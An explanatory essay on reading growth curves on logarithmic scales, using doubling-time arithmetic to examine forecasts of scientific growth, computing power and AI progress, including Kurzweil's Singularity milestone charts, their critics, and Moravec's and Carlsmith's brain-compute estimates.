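# Machine progress and the growth of human knowledge on a logarithmic scale

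## How to read growth on a logarithmic scale

Human knowledge has grown for centuries and computers have improved for decades, and researchers usually plot both on a logarithmic scale. They can't count knowledge directly, so they count a proxy, something that stands in for it, usually published papers. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) tracks publications from the seventeenth century to 2018. For machines, the proxies include operations per second and the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Many of these series are close to straight on a logarithmic chart, which makes it tempting to forecast by extending the line.

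Forecasts of machine progress and the growth of human knowledge differ widely. Some of the disagreement is over data, but a fair amount comes from how the charts are drawn, including the scales of the axes, the units, and whether a line shows a running total or a yearly amount.

### What the axis does

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis. The step from 10 to 20 is therefore as long as the step from 200 to 400, and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The axis has no zero, because repeatedly dividing a positive number by ten never reaches zero.

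Growth by a constant percentage means multiplying by the same number every year. Since the same multiple always covers the same distance on this axis, the line climbs equally far each year, and so it is straight. In symbols, a quantity that starts at A₀ and grows by a fraction g each year has, after t years, the size

A(t) = A₀ (1 + g)^t

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln A(t) = ln A₀ + t · ln(1 + g)

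which is a straight line with starting height ln A₀ and slope ln(1 + g). Bornmann and colleagues fitted lines of this kind to publication counts. To get from the slope back to a percentage they reversed the last step: a slope of 0.05 means growth of 5.1% a year, because e^0.05 is 1.051.

The slope depends only on the percentage growth. In *Graphic Methods for Presenting Facts*, an early American textbook on charts, Brinton (1914) pointed out that a rise from 100 to 200 has the same slope as a rise from 300 to 600. Parallel lines on a logarithmic chart therefore mean equal percentage growth, even if the values on one line are a million times larger than those on the other.

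Growth that forms a straight line on plain axes curves on a logarithmic scale, and vice versa. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) plotted a baby's weekly weight both ways. On plain axes the points fell roughly on a straight line, with a gain of about 1.66 ounces a day. On the logarithmic chart, where the slope shows percentage growth, the line flattened, because 1.66 ounces is about 1.5% of the baby's weight at 114 ounces but only 0.65% at 254 ounces.

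Fisher also advised choosing the scales so that the line runs at about equal angles to the two axes, since changes of slope are hard to see in a line that is nearly flat or nearly vertical. Charts that plot human knowledge and computing power together almost always break this rule. The knowledge line is nearly flat and the computing line is nearly vertical, so a reader could easily miss a real change in either growth rate.

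### Doubling time

The doubling time is the time a quantity needs to double. Setting (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

This section uses three growth rates as examples. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the scientific literature grows by 4.10% a year. The world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, projects that AI research effort will grow 25-fold a year if current trends continue. AI research effort means the research work of all running AI systems, expressed as an equivalent number of human researchers.

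For the first, ln 2 is 0.6931 and ln 1.041 is 0.0402, and dividing gives 17.3 years. For the second, 0.6931 / 0.4574 is 1.52 years, or 18 months. For the third, growing 25-fold means that 1 becomes 25, so g is 24, not 25, and 1 + g is 25. Then 0.6931 / 3.2189 is 0.215 years, or about 79 days.

| Growth per year | Slope, ln(1 + g) | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 0.040 | 17.3 years | 57 years |
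| 58% | 0.457 | 18 months | 5.0 years |
| 25-fold | 3.219 | 79 days | 261 days |

On a shared logarithmic chart, the steepest of these lines has 80 times the slope of the shallowest. Over ten years, the slowest quantity grows by half, the middle one grows about 97-fold, and the fastest would grow by a factor of nearly 10^14 if it could sustain that rate.

Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium gives the same 18-month doubling time for computing capacity, along with 34 months for telecommunications at 28% a year and 40 months for storage at 23%. The formula reproduces all three figures. The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 4.1%, where it gives 17.1 years, but it underestimates the doubling time when growth is faster. It gives 14 months instead of 18 at 58%, and 11 days instead of 79 at 25-fold growth. Fisher warned about the underlying mistake of treating growth as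 simple interest on the opening amount, which causes very large errors when the increases are large.

### Four shapes on three kinds of chart

Steady percentage growth is only one possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a single equation that covers several others:

dA/dt = k A^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on the current size of A. With r = 0, the size of A makes no difference and growth is linear. With r = 1, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, so growth is exponential. With r between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential (for r = ½, A grows with the square of time). With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic: doubling A more than doubles the speed, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches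 infinity at a finite date.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, needs one more term. Ord subtracts a braking term from the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. While A is small, the braking term has little effect and the curve is almost exactly exponential. As A nears K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

The table gives a quantity's size after t years under each type of growth, using r = 2 for the hyperbolic case, and describes how each type looks on three kinds of chart. In the last column, the horizontal axis shows years since the start.

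| Growth | Size after t years | Plain axes | Logarithmic vertical axis | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A₀ + kt | Straight | Climbs, then flattens | Nearly flat, then settles to a slope of 1 |
| Exponential | A₀ e^(kt) | Bends upwards | Straight, slope k | Bends upwards |
| Logistic | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) e^(−kt)) | S-curve | Nearly straight, then bends over to a level line at K | S-curve |
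| Hyperbolic | A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Bends up to a vertical wall | Bends up to the same wall | Bends up to the same wall |

If all four curves start at 100 and initially grow by about 10 a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, then after five years they reach 150 (linear), 155 (logistic), 165 (exponential) and 200 (hyperbolic). With noisy data, the first three would be hard to tell apart. After nine years the hyperbolic curve has reached 1,000 and the exponential curve 246. In year ten the hyperbolic formula has no finite value. After fifty years the linear curve is at 600, the logistic curve at 943, and the exponential curve at about 14,800.

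Fisher described a better test for an S-curve than judging it by eye, which is to plot the percentage growth rate against the size already reached. If growth is exponential, the points lie on a horizontal line. If it is logistic, they lie on a downward-sloping straight line, and extending that line to zero growth gives the ceiling. The points for the baby's weights were too scattered to give a clear result, as happens with any series whose yearly growth rates vary erratically.

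A line that bends upwards on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis shows faster-than-exponential growth, but such growth need not become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of the equation dA/dt = A log A, which produces a double exponential. On a logarithmic scale, this curve looks like an ordinary exponential on a linear scale, getting ever steeper but staying finite at every date. He also gives a simpler case, in which a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on. This produces growth like e^(0.05t²), which is very fast but also stays finite at every date.

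When both axes of a chart are logarithmic, a straight line represents a power of time, such as t³, and its percentage growth falls as time passes. For example, t³ grows at about 30% a year in year 10 and 3% a year in year 100. A logarithmic time axis has no zero, so the author has to choose a date to count from, and that choice changes the shape of the curve. Counting down to the date of the wall, for instance, makes the hyperbolic curve in the table a straight line. Charts of very long history often count years before the present, which gives the period from 10 to 100 years ago as much room as the period from 100 million to 1 billion years ago.

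### Stock and flow

Some lines show a stock, the total accumulated so far, and others show a flow, the amount added per year. If 1,000 papers exist and 100 more come out this year, the flow is 100 and the new stock is 1,100. Bibliographic databases give the number of papers from each year, which is a flow. Bornmann and colleagues added up these yearly numbers and fitted their curves to the running total.

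Under steady exponential growth, a stock and the flow of yearly additions to it grow by the same percentage. A stock of 1,000 that grows by 10% a year reaches 1,100, then 1,210, then 1,331. The additions are 100, 110 and 121, which also grow by 10% a year. If the yearly growth rate is g, the flow is always g/(1 + g) of the stock at the end of the year, so the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic chart. At 4.1% growth a year, the flow is 3.9% of the stock. If the stock grows 25-fold in a year, the flow is 96% of it, so nearly all of the stock is less than a year old.

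The stock and the flow stop running parallel once growth becomes unsteady. Suppose that after the first year in the example, a war cuts the yearly output from 100 papers to 50. The flow halves, but the stock still rises from 1,100 to 1,150, and its growth rate falls from 10% to 4.5%. A running total of papers cannot fall, so it smooths over bad years. For this reason alone, a chart that compares the stock of one thing with the flow of another can make the first look much steadier.

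### Units and crossings

Changing the unit of a series moves its line up or down on a logarithmic scale but does not change the slope. The new unit multiplies every number by the same factor c, and because ln(cA) = ln c + ln A, this shifts every point by ln c. At ten pages a paper, counting pages instead of papers raises the line by one factor of ten and leaves growth at 4.1%.

A crossing between lines in different units has no meaning, because its date depends on the units chosen. Suppose a chart shows scientific papers growing at 4.1% a year and computing capacity, in instructions per second, growing at 58%, and the two lines cross in 2030. Plotting computing capacity in millions of instructions per second instead lowers its line by a factor of a million. The ratio of computing capacity to papers grows by a factor of 1.58/1.041, or 1.52, each year, so the computing line needs another 33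 years to make up the difference, and the crossing moves to 2063.

The point where two lines cross can be meaningful when both lines use the same unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tries to provide a shared unit by measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. Where the AI line meets the human line, AI systems add as much as a second population of researchers of the same size would. The difficulty is then in deciding how many human researchers a given set of AI systems is worth.

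A change of unit leaves slopes the same if it multiplies every value by a constant, but not if it stretches the scale unevenly. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players. They are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and people have cited this as evidence that progress in chess is merely linear. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same progress is exponential. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points every year improves its odds by about 33% every year. Ord sees no agreed way to decide which description is right, and he thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

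### The four readings

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, reads the charts as parts of one accelerating curve that runs through biology, human culture and computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two separate trends. AI research effort is growing so much faster than human research effort that they expect it to overtake human effort and speed up technological progress. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science, argued in 1963 that scientific growth is exponential at first, then levels off towards an upper limit. The economist Charles Jones holds that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so research effort must grow exponentially just to keep technology advancing at a steady rate.

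## The view that biology, culture and computers lie on one accelerating curve

Living things stored information long before people wrote books or built computers. Kurzweil and others who share his view treat genes, brains, writing and computers as stages of one process, in which the products of each stage help create the next one faster. They plot this history as a single accelerating curve and expect computers to extend it.

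### Information in genes, brains and cultures

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1977) drew an early chart of this kind in *The Dragons of Eden*, plotting the information in genes and brains against time. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each position in a DNA molecule holds two bits, because two such questions are enough to identify which of four possible pairs of chemical letters is there. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, with a figure based on Sagan's, put a virus at about a thousand bits, a bacterium at a million, an amoeba at 500 million and a human at 6 billion.

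The slides also explain why brains became necessary in evolution. The longer an organism's DNA, the fewer copying errors it can tolerate, which limits DNA storage to roughly ten billion bits. Any further information has to be stored elsewhere. Sagan thought that an organism with "more information in its brains than in its genes" first appeared in the Carboniferous Period, which ended about 300 million years ago. Both curves are measured in bits, so the date when they cross does not depend on a choice of units.

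In *Xenology*, a book about possible extraterrestrial life, Freitas (1979) added a third curve, for human cultures, to those for genes and brains. On his chart, the information in genes hardly changes over millions of years. The brain curve climbs visibly over millions of years but hardly at all over millennia. The culture curve starts last, climbs fastest and passed the other two long ago.

The numbers behind such charts are rough. Sagan credited a DNA molecule of 5 billion positions with 20 billion bits. Each position has four options, or 2 bits, so the total should be only 10 billion bits, according to notes on the book from IIT Kanpur. That factor of two barely moves the point on a logarithmic axis. The choice of what to count matters more. Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and the Texas slides give 120 million bits for that part and 6 billion for the whole. The brain curve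 is even less certain, because nobody knows exactly how brains store information.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set out the argument point by point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The argument begins with a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process, in his broad sense, uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its progress speeds up exponentially. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas they now design each generation on computer workstations.

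In a second loop on top of the first, people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one such process, and technology as its continuation, because evolution produced the species that makes technology.

Any particular method eventually exhausts its potential. Kurzweil expects a paradigm shift, a fundamental change of approach, to keep growth going each time. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that it had kept growing through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. It doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001.

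He sees the same shortening in the rest of history. The first steps of life, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. Major changes in the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared, took tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years to emerge, and early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years.

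Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, and from this he derived his best-known forecast, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of 2000. A reader can redo the sum. If each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end, the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The first method credits the whole twentieth century with 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years, which is the figure in *Reinventing humanity*, one of his later articles. On these numbers the new century brings about a thousand times as much change as the last one.

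Kurzweil predicts a period, which he calls the Singularity, when change will become too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. In mathematics the word implies infinity, but he says growth rates will stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large".

However, the rate of progress cannot have doubled every ten years throughout the past. If it had, progress would have become 2^100, or about 10^30, times faster since the year 1000. Kurzweil says that paradigm shifts went from taking a century or two to taking a few years, a speed-up of perhaps fifty times. If all of history lies on one curve, the doubling time must have been shrinking, as his second loop requires and as his charts of milestones are meant to show.

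### How the "Countdown to Singularity" chart is built

The chart plots a list of dated milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one on the list.

Suppose a list has agriculture 10,000 years ago and the wheel, its next entry, 5,000 years later. Agriculture's point is then at 10,000 on the horizontal axis, which shows years before the present, and 5,000 on the vertical axis, which shows years until the next milestone. If the telephone is followed directly by the computer on the same list, the telephone's point lies a little over a century back, at a height of a few decades. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall roughly along a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The latest milestone has no point because nobody knows when the next one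 will come.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) traces the versions of this chart. Kurzweil printed three of them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), two with logarithmic scales on both axes and one with a linear time axis. The linear axis leaves almost no room for human history, and the line runs nearly level for billions of years and then plunges at the right-hand edge.

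Korotayev could not find the source of the data for the first chart, so he could not check it. For the "Canonical Milestones" chart, Kurzweil did name his source, a list that Theodore Modis published in 2002 and 2003. It runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Modis dated every entry, so his list is the one other researchers can test.

Kurzweil believes the charts establish that paradigm shifts have come faster and faster. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained to a critic that they also show technological evolution emerging smoothly from biological evolution. The line has no visible break where humans appear.

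### Halving intervals and a date for the wall

In his essay *2006*, on the past and future of AI, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) found a similar pattern using only human history. He measured time in 80-year lifetimes and counted back from a date he called Omega, around 2040. Each milestone on his list is half as far from Omega as the one before. The dates in this table follow from his rule.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events he lists |
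|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
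| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a brain (a forecast) |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. This margin is wide for the early entries, giving the Greek entry a window of about 500 years. The entry for 1400 still does not quite fit. A 10% margin on 640 years covers 1336 to 1464, but the Reformation began in 1517 and the Mongol Empire was at its height in the thirteenth century.

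Korotayev replaced rough matching with a fitted equation. Using Modis's list, he turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, so a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had used the same step in 2003. Korotayev then looked for the end date that gave the best fit and arrived at

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year. Around 1829, with 200 years to go, the formula gives about one milestone a century. Around the year 29, with 2,000 years to go, it gives one per millennium, and two million years ago one per million years. Every time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, the rate rises tenfold.

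This growth is hyperbolic, though Kurzweil had called it exponential. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fits both curves to Modis's list and compares them using R², which equals 1 when every point lies on the curve. The hyperbola fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, while the exponential fits poorly, with an R² of 0.28.

The equation describes nearly the same curve as Schmidhuber's table, but their end dates are eleven years apart. In the equation, each gap between milestones is 1/2.054 of the time remaining until 2029, so each milestone is 51% as far from that date as the previous one. Schmidhuber's halving rule gives exactly 50%, which corresponds to a constant of 2.

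Two further results made Korotayev confident that the pattern is real. Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva compiled their lists without knowing of each other. They used different sources and chose rather different events, yet Panov's list gives a singularity date of 2027. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population growth has the same form and also gives 2027.

Korotayev nevertheless rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude near the singular date, and thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point after which global evolution will slow down. Modis also argues that such growth follows an S-curve.

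A formula that ends in 2029 can soon be tested. If a milestone occurred in 2000, the next ones should have come in about 2014, 2021 and 2025, with infinitely many more before 2029. An infinite number of milestones cannot occur. But a determined list-maker could find something important near each of the three earlier dates, so it is hard to say what result would count against the formula.

### Curves that need no list of milestones

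Measuring a quantity can avoid arguments over milestones. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) measures complexity by the length of DNA that has a function and does not repeat. Total DNA is a poor guide to complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do. The length of functional, non-repeating DNA doubles every 376 million years, and falls close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against the date when each major group of organisms appeared.

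They then looked for later stages that this measure misses. Human and mouse genomes are about equally complex, so for the last few million years they used brain size instead. For human culture they counted Chinese characters, then scientific papers and patents.

| What Sharov and Gordon count | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Functional DNA | 376 million years |
| Brain size adjusted for body size, chimpanzee to human | 3 million years |
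| Chinese characters | 825 years |
| Patents | about 25 years |
| Scientific papers, 1900 to 1960 | 15 years |
| Single technologies such as computer chips | about 1 year |

The table is good evidence for acceleration across stages, and it uses no milestones. The individual numbers are less solid. Sharov and Gordon count about 2,500 Chinese characters 3,200 years ago and about 47,000 today. That is 4.2 doublings, or one every 760 years, not every 825. The number of characters is also a doubtful measure of what a society knows.

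A bigger difficulty is that the large jumps in speed come from switching between measures of DNA, brains, characters and papers. Sharov and Gordon fit each trend with a single doubling time, though they see signs that genomes grew slightly faster than exponentially. Joining the trends end to end assumes that they belong on a single curve, which is the point in dispute.

They put the doubling time for the functional complexity of civilization as a whole at 15 to 25 years, about 20 times longer than for single technologies. They argue that investors fund whatever is limiting growth at the time, so the technologies that attract attention are improving unusually fast, and each loses its special importance once it becomes cheap. A forecast based on computer speed extrapolates from the fastest trend available.

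Sharov and Gordon expect civilization to keep doubling about every 20 years, and in 2013 they saw no sign of an approaching singularity. They thought computing was becoming a cheap commodity and that further progress in it would matter less. That judgement predates today's AI systems and deserves little weight now, but their distinction between a single technology and a whole civilization does not depend on it.

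Sharov and Gordon also extend the line for functional DNA backwards, and it reaches a single pair of DNA letters 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, they conclude that life began elsewhere and that bacteria reached Earth from space. Other biologists have proposed instead that early evolution ran much faster than later evolution, which would mean the line was never straight. Sharov and Gordon reply that new functions take a long time to arise by trial and error and that the earliest organisms lacked efficient ways to copy themselves. The chart cannot settle the disagreement because it has no data points from the period in question.

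The Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* has a related chart, which plots the world economy's doubling time against years before 2020. The blog's author says 2020 was an arbitrary choice, made to keep negative numbers off the logarithmic axis. For most of history, the points lie near a straight line heading toward the early twenty-first century.

### Who picks the milestones

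Charts of milestones have a problem that charts of measured quantities don't. Suppose exactly one notable thing has happened in a town every year for 10,000 years. A chart of the full record would be a flat line, because every gap between events is one year. A local historian then picks seven of the events for a short history of the town.

| Event | Years ago | Gap to next event | Gap as a share of age |
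|---|---|---|---|
| First huts | 9,000 | 5,000 | 56% |
| Town wall | 4,000 | 2,800 | 70% |
| Market | 1,200 | 700 | 58% |
| Town hall | 500 | 410 | 82% |
| Railway station | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Factory closes | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| New bridge | 12 | – | – |

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the six gaps fall almost exactly on a straight line, with a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.99. Nothing in the town has sped up, but the chart makes it look as if the town has been accelerating for nine thousand years towards a singularity at about the present day.

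The historian produced the line by covering the last century about as thoroughly as several thousand years of prehistory. The gap between two events can never be longer than the time from the first event to the present. It can be much shorter only if the events are close together compared with their age, and a historian who wants to cover every era avoids such pairs. Each gap is then a similar share of its first event's age. On this kind of chart, a constant share appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, so an R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it sounds.

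Schmidhuber raised the same possibility about his own list. He suggested that people may devote equal space in their memories and history books to time intervals that get exponentially longer further into the past. Important events would then seem to accelerate towards the present, whatever century people lived in. He also disclosed that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see Omega, so he might be picking out patterns that suit him.

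Jaron Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, suggested that Kurzweil might be "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve. He gave two lists of his own. The first goes from Sputnik to Apollo to the space shuttle to a series of failed Mars missions, which suggests that space exploration is winding down. The second starts with American independence in 1776 and continues through the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The gaps between these events shrink from most of a century to a few years, which implies a singularity in about 1969. Lanier, who was nine that year, recalls that many people felt such a moment coming and were disappointed when it did not arrive.

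He also objected to treating the Cambrian explosion and a modern invention as events of the same kind. The choice of what counts as one event changes the gaps between events. If a list-maker splits the Industrial Revolution into steam, textiles and railways, three short gaps replace one longer one. List-makers can do this far more often with the recent past than with the distant past, because more is known about it.

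The best defense of the accelerating curve is that Modis and Panov independently got nearly the same date. This makes it unlikely that either of them chose events to fit the curve. It does less to rule out a shared bias, since anyone who summarizes billions of years from the surviving evidence will list recent events more densely. World population is better evidence because it is a count rather than a list of selected events, although its growth has slowed since the 1960s.

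History may still have accelerated, because real acceleration towards a date near the present would produce the same straight line as the historian's choices. Lists written in 1700, 1800 or 1900 could help distinguish the two explanations. The pattern comes from the list-makers if each list converges on the year it was written, and from history if they all converge on the early twenty-first century.

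### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil on extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity*, a September 2005 blog post for Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum drew an extension of the line to the previous month, by which point major inventions would be arriving about a week apart. Drum was not sceptical about machine intelligence and thought the trends in computing "pretty indisputable", but he asked why, if the chart was right, the Singularity was still forty years away.

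Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot validly extrapolate from a chart with two logarithmic axes. One can do so only from a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and only after checking that the growth will not run into a limit. He said that the milestone chart is meant only to show that change sped up in the past, and that a logarithmic time axis cannot extend into the future at all.

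He is right about the axis. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the line never gets past today, however far it continues to the right.

But Drum had filled in thirty years that had already happened, not the future, and the line failed badly in those years. It failed because it counts back from the present, which forces the gaps to shrink to nothing today, whatever day it is. Korotayev's equation counts back from 2029 and gives a gap of about 12 years for 2005, which is at least believable. Moving the end date answers Drum's objection, but it gives the curve a true mathematical singularity in a particular year, which Kurzweil does not want.

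Kevin Kelly took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that any such chart will show a singularity at time zero, which is always now. A chart drawn in 1800 would have shown it in 1800. According to Kelly, linear axes do not solve the problem, because an exponential curve drawn on them looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, wherever that end is. Philip Winston illustrated this by redrawing one curve with ten more years added each time. The part that had looked nearly vertical then looked flat, and the curve looked nearly vertical at its new end.

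Kelly's point holds for exponential growth, which looks the same from anywhere on the curve, and for lists that get denser towards the day of writing, as with the town historian. It fails for a real hyperbola with a fixed end date. Under Korotayev's equation, milestones around 1800 were about 111 years apart, so someone who plotted milestones against years before 1800 would have seen the gaps level off at about a century rather than fall towards zero.

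Kurzweil replied in May 2006. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that only a chart with an ordinary time axis can be extended into the future. He pointed to one in his book that shows how many years people took to adopt successive communication technologies, from the telephone and television to the mobile phone. He largely agreed with Kelly about infinity. His comparison was to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are large but finite.

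He also agreed that an exponential curve has no special point, but he denied that this makes the Singularity a mirage. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the internet grew from 10 million computers to 80 million in the same length of time. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed daily life.

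This argument is better than the milestone charts and does not rely on them. It makes the Singularity depend on technology reaching a certain level, such as the computing power of a human brain, rather than on the steepness of the line. Kurzweil estimates when technology will reach that level from separate forecasts of computing power per dollar.

Kelly has since moved some way towards him. After he republished the essay on Substack, a reader commented that a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a system is organized, can happen while the underlying quantity grows smoothly. A 2026 reply, apparently from Kelly, accepts this and says that the essay confused runaway growth with a phase transition, and that a transition could come "any day now".

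## The view that machines are overtaking a slow human trend

Forecasting when machines will reach a human level, as Kurzweil does, takes only a simple chart, with a steep line for machines and a flat or slowly rising one for people. If both lines use the same unit, the date when they cross follows from a short formula:

years to crossing = ln(H / M) / (m − h)

H and M are the human and machine values today, and h and m are the slopes of the two lines, given by ln(1 + g). If the human value is 1,000 times the machine value and stays constant while the machine value doubles every year, the lines will cross in about ten years (6.91 / 0.69).

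The ratio H/M is usually the hardest part to know. But the date depends on the ratio's logarithm, so when the machine line is steep, even a large error in the ratio changes the date only a little. Forecasters have made this comparison for computing power, written text and research effort, and the machine line gets steeper each time.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS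 (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the retina calculation had given a figure ten times higher, one part in 300 would have sounded just as plausible.

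The figure had also changed over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. A typical AI program in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, so computing power had to grow 200,000-fold, or double 17.6 times. At the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. It would take until 2024 if each doubling took 18 months, and until 2033 if each took two years. His forecast therefore allowed for progress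 to slow considerably.

Progress in computing did slow down, but Moravec's forecast still looks about right. He expected a computer with a certain amount of power to cost $1,000 by 2030. In 2020 a V100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, had that power, about 10^14 operations a second, and cost about $10,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites 1.35-fold yearly growth in the computing power per dollar of new AI chips. At that rate, the price of the same power would fall tenfold in 7.7 years, reaching $1,000 in about 2028. This estimate treats one of Moravec's instructions as equal to one arithmetic operation on the chip, and it leaves out the rest of the computer.

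The V100 figures come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's own mechanisms, and found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second is enough. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the retina's own computing needs are uncertain and it may differ too much from the rest of the brain. Moravec's figure nevertheless falls inside Carlsmith's range.

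Starting from the V100's price and applying the 1.35-fold rate gives a date for each estimate.

| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2020 |
| 10^14 | Moravec | 2028 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 2035 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2051 |
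| 10^21 | Carlsmith puts the chance of needing more below 10% | 2081 |

The plausible range alone covers 31 years, but it would cover 13 if computing power per dollar still doubled every year. The later dates depend on chips improving at the same rate for decades, so they illustrate the uncertainty and are not forecasts.

### Hardware without a program

Researchers could have enough computing power and still not know what programs to run on it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought a lack of computing power held AI back. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because researchers with shrinking budgets bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. When the power began to double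 every year after 1990, programs that read text, recognized speech and steered cars began to work. Computer chess researchers had access to far more powerful machines throughout, and their programs kept improving.

Moravec's history is good evidence that computing power was necessary, but it doesn't show that matching the computing power of one brain is sufficient. Carlsmith explains why it may not be. Training a modern AI program takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition model uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

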